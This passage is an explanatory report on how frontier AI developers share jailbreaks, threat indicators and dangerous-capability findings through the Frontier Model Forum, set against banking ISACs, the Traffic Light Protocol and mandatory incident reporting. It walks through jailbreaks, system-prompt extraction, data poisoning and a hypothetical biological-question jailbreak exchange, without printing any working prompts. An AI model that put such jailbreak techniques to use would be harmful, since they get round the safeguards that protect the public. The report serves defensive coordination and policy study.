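# Information-sharing bodies for frontier AI: what they exchange, on what mandates, and why they are kept apart from mandatory reporting

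## What is an information-sharing body, and how does sharing differ from reporting?

An information-sharing body is an organisation through which companies, and sometimes governments, exchange security and safety information under agreed rules. American banks and telephone companies have run such bodies since about 2000, mainly to warn one another about cyberattacks. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems built on them) have begun to do the same. Their best-established channel is the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), an industry-funded non-profit. Leading developers set it up in 2023, and its members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025.

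AI developers exchange information about vulnerabilities, which are flaws that can compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. The usual example is a jailbreak, an input that gets past the model's safeguards. Developers also exchange threat indicators, which are evidence that points to an attack or an attacker, such as an account pattern, an internet address or a method. They also tell one another about capabilities of concern, things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

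Incident reporting means notifying a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has happened, usually because a law requires it. It differs from information sharing in its rules, recipients and timing, though people often confuse the two.

### Why one developer's discovery matters to its rivals

Frontier developers build their models in similar ways. They train a large neural network on text and code, train it further to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. This similarity suggests that a jailbreak exploiting a shared weakness, such as a tendency to answer dangerous questions framed as fiction, may work on several companies' models. Some jailbreaks depend on a quirk of one model and don't work on others, so a company that hears of one still has to test it on its own systems.

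Attackers move between targets more predictably. Route Fifty's *NIST drafts cyber threat info sharing guidance* (2014) gave the standard reasoning from computer security that attackers often use similar strategies, tools and methods against many organisations, so what one victim learns can help others limit the damage from later attacks. The same should hold for people who misuse AI. Someone banned by one developer can open an account with another the same afternoon, and only the first developer knows the reason for the ban. Developers also benefit from learning about capabilities of concern in rivals' models. If one company's tests show that its new model gives real help with a pathogen, a competitor about to release a model of similar strength has good reason to run the same test first.

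### The ISAC, a model from banking

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a body, usually serving one industry, that collects threat information and circulates it among its members. Gregory Baer, an assistant secretary at the US Treasury, explained to a Senate subcommittee in May 2000 why the government had encouraged banks to set one up. The first instinct of a company under a crippling attack, he said, is "not to highlight its problems to the public", nor is it to spare its competitors the same fate (USIS Washington File, *Excerpts*, 2000).

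The idea came from the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63*, which President Bill Clinton signed on 22 May 1998. In it, Clinton told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, to create a center that would gather, analyse, sanitise and share information about threats and weaknesses. He didn't require any company to join, and he left the design to the private sector. He used the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a model, and envisaged a center with deep technical expertise and no regulatory or law-enforcement mission. He also asked for studies of the legal liability that companies might incur by sharing information, which AI developers now worry about too.

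Clinton's directive refers to a single center. FS-ISAC, the body the financial industry later built, now describes the directive as a call for every sector to establish its own. The sectors did so, though the directive did not require it.

Finance was among the first industries to set up a center. Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers announced its opening on 1 October 1999, and the Department of the Treasury's *Press Releases* (1999) list twelve organisations that had confirmed in writing that they were interested, including Citigroup, Bank of America and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The participating companies paid for the center, and a private contractor managed it. Firms would share information anonymously, which Summers said was "to encourage candor", and in real time, so that others could prepare for a similar attack. According to NSTAC, a committee that advises the president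 on telecommunications, an existing coordinating center became the telecommunications industry's ISAC in early 2000.

Baer called the financial center "an important experiment, but still just an experiment", and its early record was mixed. By his account, members successfully shared critical information when they faced denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. Sharing worked less well during the "Love Bug" email worm of 4 May 2000. A center of this kind has little to circulate beyond what its members send in, and only a few firms reported the worm, either because they were too busy with their own problems or because they assumed that everyone already knew. The center's operator posted a notice early that morning, but the paging system failed to reach all the members.

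### How an indicator travels

The procedure has since grown more elaborate. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, a bank that notices something suspicious, such as repeated attempts to take over customers' accounts, may submit what it has found but is not obliged to. Software first checks that the submission comes from a genuine member and extracts the indicators, which NIST (2017), the US standards institute, defines as technical artifacts or observables that suggest an attack. The software then compares them with commercial databases and earlier reports and adds any context it finds. An analyst assesses the submission, and FS-ISAC sends an alert to groups of members sorted by region, membership tier or interest. The alert describes the threat, its severity and recommended remedies. Members can also receive the indicators in an automated feed that their security software reads directly.

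The alert does not name the bank that raised the alarm unless the bank has agreed to it. Removing the name from the header may not be enough, because other details in a submission can identify its sender. FS-ISAC also runs a separate forum for central banks and regulators, where submitters are responsible for removing such details. Its staff then check every anonymous submission for references to the person or company that sent it.

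Regulators and supervisors may not use the banks' own channels, except for specifically authorised staff who need the information, for instance to protect their own infrastructure. The Federal Reserve's early interest fits that exception, because Summers described the Fed as joining as a provider of payment systems. FS-ISAC works with police and government security centers, but it gives them information from a member only with that member's explicit permission.

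An AI company would submit somewhat different material. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provides a checklist in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), a guide to voluntary sharing with the agency and its industry partners. Besides the usual addresses and timestamps, CISA asks for the model's name and version, the adversarial prompt, and the part of the response that shows the attack succeeded. The agency then validates, anonymises and enriches what it receives, much as an ISAC would.

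The banking model fits frontier AI badly in two ways. CISA's playbook covers only cybersecurity and excludes risks to human life and health, so a capability of concern has no obvious place in it. There may be no attacker to name or address to block. Anonymity is also harder to keep in a small group. FS-ISAC has member firms in more than 70 countries, while the Forum has only a handful of members, and the wording of a jailbroken answer may reveal whose model produced it.

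### Labels that limit onward sharing

Anonymity protects the sender, and security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender attaches to a message, to limit how widely recipients share the content. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* defines five labels. Recipients may share a RED message only with people who took part in the exchange, an AMBER+STRICT message only within their organisation, an AMBER message also with their organisation's clients, a GREEN message with the wider community, and a CLEAR message with anyone. A recipient who wants to share a message more widely than its label allows must get explicit permission from the source.

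An engineer who receives a jailbreak marked AMBER+STRICT may show it to colleagues who train the model, but not send it to a partner company. FIRST, the international association of incident response teams that maintains the protocol, added this label in version 2.0 in August 2022 and renamed the WHITE label CLEAR (CISA, 2023).

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines an "organization" as a group with formal membership and common policies, which can be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing organisation. "Inside the organisation" might therefore mean one company or every member company. FS-ISAC removes this ambiguity for its own members with narrower wording. They may share AMBER material with staff who need to know it and with service providers whose contracts bind them to secrecy. FS-ISAC treats unlabelled material as AMBER and holds former members to the same restrictions.

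Members can still forward a labelled message, so the label depends on the agreement they sign and the risk of losing access if they break it. This is one reason these bodies vet applicants before admitting them.

### Sharing, reporting, response and disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) defines information sharing as the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, generally before any particular event. It defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. Incident response means containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident. The developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response, sometimes with help from outside lawyers,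 forensic consultants or government agencies.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| **Direction** | Multi-directional | One-way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on context |
| **Purpose** | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security across the ecosystem | Containment and remediation |
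| **Actors** | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators, oversight bodies | Internal teams, affected parties |

This scheme is the Frontier Model Forum's own, and the Forum answers to companies with a stake in how sharing is separated from reporting. The scheme is still useful, though rough in places. Its row on actors names the authorities that receive incident reports but omits the companies that write them. The brief gives the direction of incident response as "depends on context", while slides with the same title, which the Forum prepared for a NIST workshop two days after the brief, give it as two-way or many-way. The slides are also blunter than the brief in stating that the Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

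Government can receive information through both sharing and reporting, so the recipient alone does not distinguish them. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, a developer is sharing information when it briefs an agency on a surprising test result because it thinks the agency ought to know. It is reporting when an event has met written criteria and it must notify the authority. The Forum acknowledges that companies sometimes report voluntarily too, which makes the distinction slightly less clear. Even then, a report follows a particular event, which sharing does not require.

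Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which the Forum's table does not cover, is the practice of telling the maker of a flawed product about the flaw before telling the public. The finder contacts the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publication, with the aim of having the fix ready before attackers learn of the flaw. An agency may act as go-between. In its AI playbook, CISA directs people who hold a non-public proof of concept, a working demonstration of a flaw, to its disclosure process because the material is so sensitive. Rival companies have no special standing, so they may learn of the flaw when the public does unless someone also shares it with them.

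### One jailbreak, followed through

Suppose an engineer testing their own company's AI model finds a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to give instructions it should refuse to give. Nobody has used it, and nobody has been harmed. The Forum groups such a finding with precursor events and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and considers voluntary sharing the better channel for them. The company repairs its safeguards and may send the technique, suitably labelled, to the other members so that they can test it on their own models. It does not have to file an incident report unless a law requires one even for events this minor.

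If an independent researcher had found the jailbreak, the first step would be coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer privately and doesn't publish until a fix is ready. If the jailbreak also worked on three other companies' models, the researcher would have to tell all four developers, and publication wouldn't be safe until the slowest had a fix.

Next, the company finds in its logs a cluster of accounts already using the technique. In incident response, staff close the accounts, tighten the filters and work out what the users obtained. The company can now also share the pattern of those accounts as a threat indicator, which other developers can look for in their own logs.

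Further tests might show that the jailbroken model gives competent help with a pathogen. That is a capability of concern, and rivals have reason to know about it even after the jailbreak is fixed, because the next jailbreak may expose the same knowledge. If the company also chose to brief a government agency, that would still be sharing.

Incident reporting is required when an event meets the criteria in a law, for instance because someone used the model's answers and people were hurt. The developer must then notify the designated authority by the legal deadline, regardless of what it has already told its competitors. The authority needs to know what happened, when and to whom, while a competitor's safety team mostly needs the prompt.

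## What was the Frontier Model Forum founded to do?

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they were forming the Frontier Model Forum. All four had just promised the White House that they would set up or join a body of roughly this kind.

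### The promise to the White House

The second of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards.

The detailed wording is weaker than this heading suggests. The companies commit to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they can develop shared standards and best practices, and they say the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new capabilities and threats. A company could arguably meet this commitment by joining a standards group, without ever telling a rival about a jailbreak. The companies also promise to work closely with governments, civil society and academia, but only "as appropriate".

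The White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their commitments. PBS reported at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In *Noteworthy* (2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The White House also wanted new laws, and the companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on much the same issues came into force.

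### What the four founders announced

The founders' joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), lists four objectives for the new body: advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge about trust and safety risks, and supporting the use of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The announcement does not mention the White House commitments, but the founders took the examples in the last objective almost word for word from the eighth commitment, so they probably had the commitments in mind when they drafted it.

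The Frontier Model Forum has since dropped that last objective. *Our mission* lists its three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to facilitate information sharing.

The founders said the Forum's sharing mandate was to establish "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders", following good practice in responsible disclosure from fields such as cybersecurity. They named only companies and governments, and did not define "relevant stakeholders". Academics and civil society appear elsewhere in the announcement, under the broader objective of sharing knowledge about risks. A published paper on how to test a model would serve that objective, but a working jailbreak has to be passed on through a confidential channel. The Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing*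 now describes the founding mandate more broadly, as a mechanism "between industry, civil society, and government".

The first two mandates have produced work that outsiders can inspect. For its best-practices mandate, the Forum has published briefs and technical reports on how developers test models and when they should add safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), one brief from March 2025 proposes sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: public, trusted experts only, and company only. The Forum's more recent *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes a common way of rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is taking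 public comments on the framework until 21 December 2026.

For the second mandate, the founders and several philanthropic partners created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, the biosecurity group SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work on viruses. A test like this also helps with information sharing, because companies need to measure a capability of concern the same way to compare it.

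### Who runs the Forum and who pays for it

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations and similar bodies. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank where he had directed an initiative on AI and emerging technology. The founders announced his appointment on 25 October 2023. He answers to an operating board of representatives from the member companies.

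The annual report lists one board member for each company: Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. Four of the six have titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. Crampton is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Specialists from the companies do the technical work in separate groups on biology, cyber capabilities and security.

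Member fees fund the organisation. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If all six members paid the same amount, each contributed about $500,000 in 2025.

The founders also promised to set up an advisory board "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months, and repeated the promise in October 2023. An earlier version of the Forum's *Our mission* page still said that a global advisory board, with members from academia and civil society, would inform its work. The current version mentions only the operating board.

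To join, a company must meet three criteria, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out in detail:

- **Capability:** it must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record:** it must acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support outside research. Its safety reviews must be capable of delaying or suspending a model's deployment.
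- **Contribution:** it must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

The Forum's founders originally defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models", which, read literally, no existing model could do. The Forum now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms, on standard benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. It says it chose the broader definition to include more companies that could contribute.

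Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum required both to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in development. Of the seven companies that made the first commitments to the White House, only Inflection was still not a member. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when Meserole testified to a US House subcommittee.

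The Forum says that it does not lobby, but others expected it to. On the day of the launch, Fortune magazine described it in a headline as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby" (Confino, 2023). Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told the magazine that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying.

Whether the testimony counts as lobbying depends on the definition. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) cited the Forum's policy against lobbying and said that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels, including the Forum's, "rather than creating entirely new channels". He argued that trusted relationships already exist and that building on them would be faster. He may be right, but this is advice to legislators that favours the organisation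 he runs, and it would count as lobbying under Fagan's broad definition.

### Twenty months from mandate to agreement

The first sign of work on confidential sharing came three months after the launch. In their joint statement of 25 October, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the four companies said they were developing "a new responsible disclosure process" that AI labs would use to tell one another about vulnerabilities, potentially dangerous capabilities and ways to mitigate them. This went further than ordinary coordinated disclosure because competitors would also hear about a flaw.

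As their one example, the founders wrote that some members had already discovered "capabilities, trends, and mitigations" for AI in national security, and that the companies' combined research could serve as a case study for refining the process. They did not name the companies, the models or the capabilities. Nor did they say whether the findings concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks or something else, or whether any company had yet shared them with a rival.

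Over the following year, the Forum's public statements concentrated on other work. In February 2024 it joined the consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body within NIST that worked on testing AI systems. It also set up its specialist groups. In a progress update of 29 August 2024, the Forum described information sharing mainly as telling the public and policymakers about its work, and did not mention the disclosure process.

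According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* of 28 March 2025, the Forum had spent the previous year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what companies could share voluntarily and to establish legal protections. It had also run trial briefings on material that members were publishing, including OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models and several jailbreak techniques from Anthropic, and had helped notify researchers at the other companies. The trials tested whether a warning could reach the right people, but they did little to test confidentiality, since the findings were meant for publication.

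*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an outside assessment that covers most of this period. It scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, four of which concern information sharing. A company earned a point on an indicator only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

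| Indicator | Companies with credit, out of 16 | Main basis for the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism | 16 | Membership of the AI Safety Institute's consortium |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | Public documentation |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | Largely membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 | Agreements giving the AI Safety Institute access to models |

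The first row confirms how little the promise to join a forum required. Every company met it by joining a government consortium, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared information on risks there. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the last row, had each made their own arrangement with the institute rather than going through the Forum.

Companies may have shared information despite the low scores, since confidential exchanges leave few public traces and the scoring stopped three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement. The Forum's six members had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership may have encouraged good practice, but the Forum admits only companies that can already document their safety work, which could explain the gap by itself.

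### Why members came first

The March 2025 agreement, covered in the next section, restricted sharing to member companies "at this stage". This first version excluded civil society and governments, although the founders had named governments in the mandate.

When the Forum announced the agreement, it gave no direct reason for the restriction, but stressed that the sharing was "narrowly scoped" and that legal protections had to be in place. Meserole gave more of the reasoning in his testimony, saying that companies need to know what antitrust and export control law allows them to tell one another, and when the public could obtain sensitive information they volunteer to a government agency. Six companies that had already spent a year negotiating could settle the first question with their lawyers, but not the second, because governments decide what happens to information they hold. These legal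 questions made starting with members a reasonable way to get something working, but they don't explain why later steps should favour companies again.

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also said it would set up further channels among industry, governments and other stakeholders "as needed". It gave no date for either step.

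The four founding companies wrote the Forum's mandate themselves, although the same update says "we were given a mandate" when the Forum was founded. The White House had obtained a promise to establish or join some forum, without specifying its members, its governance or the information to exchange. The companies have also been free to interpret the mandate since. In 2023 they wrote of sharing information on "AI safety and risks" in general. By 2025 they had limited the agreement to key risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks, which may be a sensible choice of priorities for a small organisation.

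On the first day, Fagan told Confino that companies know how their models work and that regulators will "always be behind". Lawmakers therefore have to rely on industry expertise, he said, while making sure that the industry does not in effect write its own rules. He considered policymakers, not the Forum, responsible for preventing undue influence.

Industry control is not unusual for a body of this kind, as the American banks' center shows. Companies may also speak more freely when no regulator is present. These are good reasons to keep outsiders away from the exchanges, but not from decisions about the Forum's scope or who may join. The advisory board could have given academics and civil society a say in those decisions without showing them jailbreaks or other sensitive information that companies share.

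## What do the companies share through the Forum, and on what terms?

All six members of the Forum have signed the agreement it announced on 28 March 2025. Meserole described it to Congress as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement", which suggests a contract separate from the terms of membership. Members can tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and may use what they learn only to make frontier AI safer and more secure. The Forum has published summaries of these terms but not the agreement itself.

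### What falls inside the three categories

The Frontier Model Forum says that, across all three categories, the agreement covers only information unique to frontier AI, and that its purpose is to manage key risks to national security and public safety. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum explained that it had chosen risks that are hard to handle through channels designed for more general AI. The agreement therefore doesn't cover other problems, such as a model giving biased hiring advice.

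The Forum's definition of vulnerabilities covers flaws in a model's "intended functionality" as well as in its safety and security. Its examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). In February 2026 the Forum added that members may share "artifacts" as well as information, which presumably means the prompts themselves. The prompts are useful because an engineer can rarely test a jailbreak from a description alone.

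Read literally, "intended functionality" would cover almost any bug, such as a model miscounting the letters in a word. The restriction to serious risks excludes such bugs, but other cases are harder to settle. For example, some techniques get a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it before a user types anything. A company that regards those instructions as confidential could call this a vulnerability, but Anthropic, which publishes its own system prompts, does not. Two members could therefore find the same flaw and disagree about whether it should be shared.

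The threats covered are those aimed at "unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". The Forum's examples are threat actors, attack vectors (the routes an attacker takes) and cyber-threat indicators. This wording fits attacks on models better than attacks carried out with a model's help. For example, a fraudster who asks a model for ordinary-looking business emails and uses them to deceive victims hasn't broken into the model and arguably hasn't manipulated it either. But the Forum's trial briefings before the agreement drew on OpenAI's reports about people who misuse its models, so members may read "manipulation" broadly.

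Adversarial distillation (training a rival model on another company's outputs in breach of its terms) is another borderline case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect it, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed its involvement. Distillation counts as unauthorised access if a company's terms of service determine what it has authorised, but some of the harm is commercial.

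The Forum's examples of capabilities of concern relate to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human direction. When it announced the agreement, the Forum also used the much broader phrase "capability advances". That phrase would cover a model becoming far better at writing advertisements, which would interest competitors but doesn't threaten society on a large scale.

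It is less clear how new a capability must be to cause concern. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines one that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a real software flaw, in December 2021, when (it assumes) no other tool could find it. That jailbreak would rate as severe. If the same technique let a present-day model find Log4Shell, it would add nothing, because every security scanner now detects the flaw. Anthropic was not writing about the Forum's categories, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a test result that warrants a warning this year may be common knowledge next year.

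Many findings fit two categories. If a flaw lets planted documents change a model's behaviour, the flaw is a vulnerability and the group planting the documents is a threat. Choosing the wrong category probably does little harm, because the Forum applies the same list of permitted uses to everything members share. It matters more whether a finding fits any category.

Companies can share defences through the Forum, although defences are not one of its three categories. Information must "relate to" one of the categories, and a defence against jailbreaks does. The Forum reports that members have shared "enhanced safety protocols".

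### What recipients may do with the information

The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses in its May 2026 brief. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|---|
| **Spotting and handling attacks** | Threat detection and security | Improve detection, compile signs of compromise and profile attackers |
| | Monitoring and detection systems | Look for anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or potential misuse |
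| | Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| **Testing** | Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker |
| | Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix gaps in its own systems |
| **Building defences** | Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods |
| | Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps |
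| **Research and internal rules** | Safety research | Advance research on responsible development and enable independent evaluations |
| | Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on AI safety and security |

A cautious company lawyer would advise against sharing anything without a limit on how recipients could use it. Suppose a company sends its competitors a thousand prompts that got past its safeguards, together with the model's answers. A competitor can use the prompts to train a filter that blocks similar requests to its own model, but it could also train its product on the answers to improve its chemistry or programming. The prompts also show which requests the sender's filter misses, and with enough of them an engineer could start to work out how the filter operates. Test results on a capability of concern may be even more sensitive, since they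 can reveal how strong an unreleased model is.

The Forum worded several of the uses with this problem in mind. Vulnerability assessments cover only "an organization's own systems", so a company can't rely on that use to probe a competitor's model. A recipient may generate synthetic data (artificial training examples) from what it receives, but only to fix known safety gaps. None of the nine uses covers advertising, so a company that learned of a jailbreak through the Forum could not tell customers that its own model withstands it while a named rival's does not.

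Purposes are hard to separate in practice, though. If a company trains its filter on shared jailbreaks, the filter may also refuse fewer harmless questions, which improves the product. "Safety research" is a broad term, and the Forum explicitly includes capability evaluations in it. Once a company has trained a model, outsiders can't easily tell which prompts it used or why. The Forum has not said whether it or the sender may audit a recipient. Compliance probably depends on the contract and on each member's wish to keep receiving material.

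### The legal and technical arrangements

The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical infrastructure supports secure, confidential exchange, protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another. Protecting intellectual property presumably means that a company keeps its rights in any prompts or datasets it sends. The Forum has also written protocols and policies for each category of information. Beyond the list of permitted uses, it has published almost nothing about how these arrangements work.

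The Forum calls the sharing voluntary and describes what members "may" share, so they probably have no duty to share anything in particular. Members must contribute to the Forum's activities, but the Forum has not said whether that includes this exchange. It also has not said how quickly a company should pass on an urgent warning, whether a sender can stay anonymous or choose its recipients, what penalty follows a leak or misuse, or what a company must do with other members' information if it leaves.

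The American banks' center publishes its operating rules, which answer several of these questions, including those about anonymity and former members. The Forum has good reason to keep its technical set-up secret, because a store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. But it could publish any deadlines or penalties without helping an attacker.

### From a discovery to a retrained filter

The Forum has not described any exchange from start to finish, so the case below is hypothetical. Its categories and permitted uses come from the Forum, and the steps marked "inferred" are based on ordinary security practice.

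1. Testers at company A find a way of wording biological questions that gets past their model's safeguards, so that the model answers questions it should refuse.
2. *Inferred:* A's engineers begin repairing the safeguards, while its biologists judge how much the answers would help someone who wanted to cause harm.
3. A classifies the finding. The technique is a vulnerability. If the answers give real help towards a weapon, A has also found a capability of concern, and if its logs show outsiders using the technique, it has a threat to share as well.
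4. *Inferred:* A decides how much to send. Other companies need the wording of the questions to run a test, but they don't need the dangerous answers. A might replace those with a short description of how detailed and accurate they were.
5. *Inferred:* A's lawyers check that the material gives away nothing about prices or product plans, and A sends it through the Forum's private channel. The Forum says it brings together the teams that build technical solutions to these risks, so the likely recipients at company B are its specialists in biology and safeguards.
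6. B tries the technique on its own model, which the Forum permits as a vulnerability assessment. *Inferred:* B's testers also try variations, because a small change in wording may succeed where the original fails.
7. The technique works, and B retrains its filter, which the Forum permits under "safeguards". *Inferred:* B writes many variants of the questions, mixes in harmless ones from students and doctors so that the filter learns the difference, and repeats the test.
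8. *Inferred:* B tells A what it found, including any variation that might defeat A's repair.

B would need a large set of dangerous questions to run a broad test in step 6. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Nemesys Insights has developed about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats with money from the AI Safety Fund. At the end of 2025, the dataset was still awaiting a review of whether releasing it would create a hazard.

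The Forum's advice might complicate step 4. If A's result belongs in the company-only tier that the Forum proposed for biological test results, A has to decide whether telling a competitor would follow that advice. The agreement allows A to share the result but, as far as the published summaries show, doesn't require A to do so.

A stricter filter also has a drawback for B, because it will block more legitimate questions. Anthropic describes this trade-off in the cybersecurity filters on its model Claude Fable 5. It set a wide "safety margin", so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. As a result, the filters miss fewer dangerous requests but also block some harmless ones. A biology teacher using B's model might notice the stricter filter without learning that a discovery at A had prompted it.

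### What the Forum says the first year produced

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in the three categories, including security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and the safety protocols described earlier. A jailbreak repository is presumably a collection of known techniques. A company can use one to test a new model against many attacks before release instead of waiting for a separate warning about each one.

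The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a professional testing a client's network with permission and a criminal preparing to break in may use the same words to ask a model for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and for now it aims to block such requests on Fable 5.

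The Forum's resources include evaluation datasets and documents on emerging practice for model outputs, which probably set out what a model should and should not answer. They cover cyber and biological risks. Companies have a practical reason to compare their approaches, since a user refused by one model can put the same question to another.

By May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was calling the first year's results "promising" and reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe the improvements, say which companies had contributed or give the number of exchanges.

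In February the Forum said it aimed to share more about the dual-use resources later in the year, and in May it said the same about lessons from the information-sharing work. Its *Publications* page, with entries up to 31 July 2026, lists no later report devoted to either.

The Frontier Model Forum's framework for rating cyber jailbreaks followed in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank software flaws. The Forum does not present the framework as a product of the sharing agreement, but it would help companies that receive jailbreaks through the agreement decide which to fix first. The Forum warns that without a common method, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their time on minor ones.

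Anthropic's draft scale, published earlier in 2026, uses almost the same four criteria, so the Forum's framework may have come from it or from the same discussions. Anthropic adds up the scores to place a jailbreak on one of five levels, from informational to critical, and assessors may then raise the level but not lower it. The Forum calls its framework preliminary and is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings. The framework applies only to cyber jailbreaks, so companies A and B could not use it to agree on how serious their biological jailbreak was.

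### Opening the channel to other companies

The Forum describes its plan to pilot sharing with non-members as "expanding participation" in the existing agreement, so other frontier developers might sign it without joining the Forum. That would be easier if it is a side agreement. In May 2026 the Forum said it was "working to" include other frontier AI companies. It was more tentative about governments, with which it would "explore appropriate information sharing". According to Meserole, many developers already have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including one with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models.

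The Forum has not named the companies it has in mind or said what they would have to prove to take part. Its members had to document a record of safety work before joining. A developer without such a record may have weak safeguards and much to gain from a warning about a new jailbreak, but members would also have less reason to trust it with that warning. The Forum could at first share only less sensitive material with such a company, or let each sender decide whether newcomers receive a particular warning.

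The Forum also wants to use the channel to distribute safety tools that would help other developers but are too sensitive to publish. An obvious candidate is a set of test questions about weapons, which a smaller developer could use to check a model before release without hiring specialists to write them. The Forum would mainly have to control who receives such tools, whereas a new jailbreak also reveals a vulnerability in the reporting company's model.

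## What does the law let competing developers tell each other?

In the hypothetical exchange between companies A and B, A's lawyers checked that the material revealed nothing about prices or product plans because of antitrust law. Congress made an exception to that law for information about cyberattacks in 2015, years before anyone sold access to frontier models.

### What antitrust law forbids

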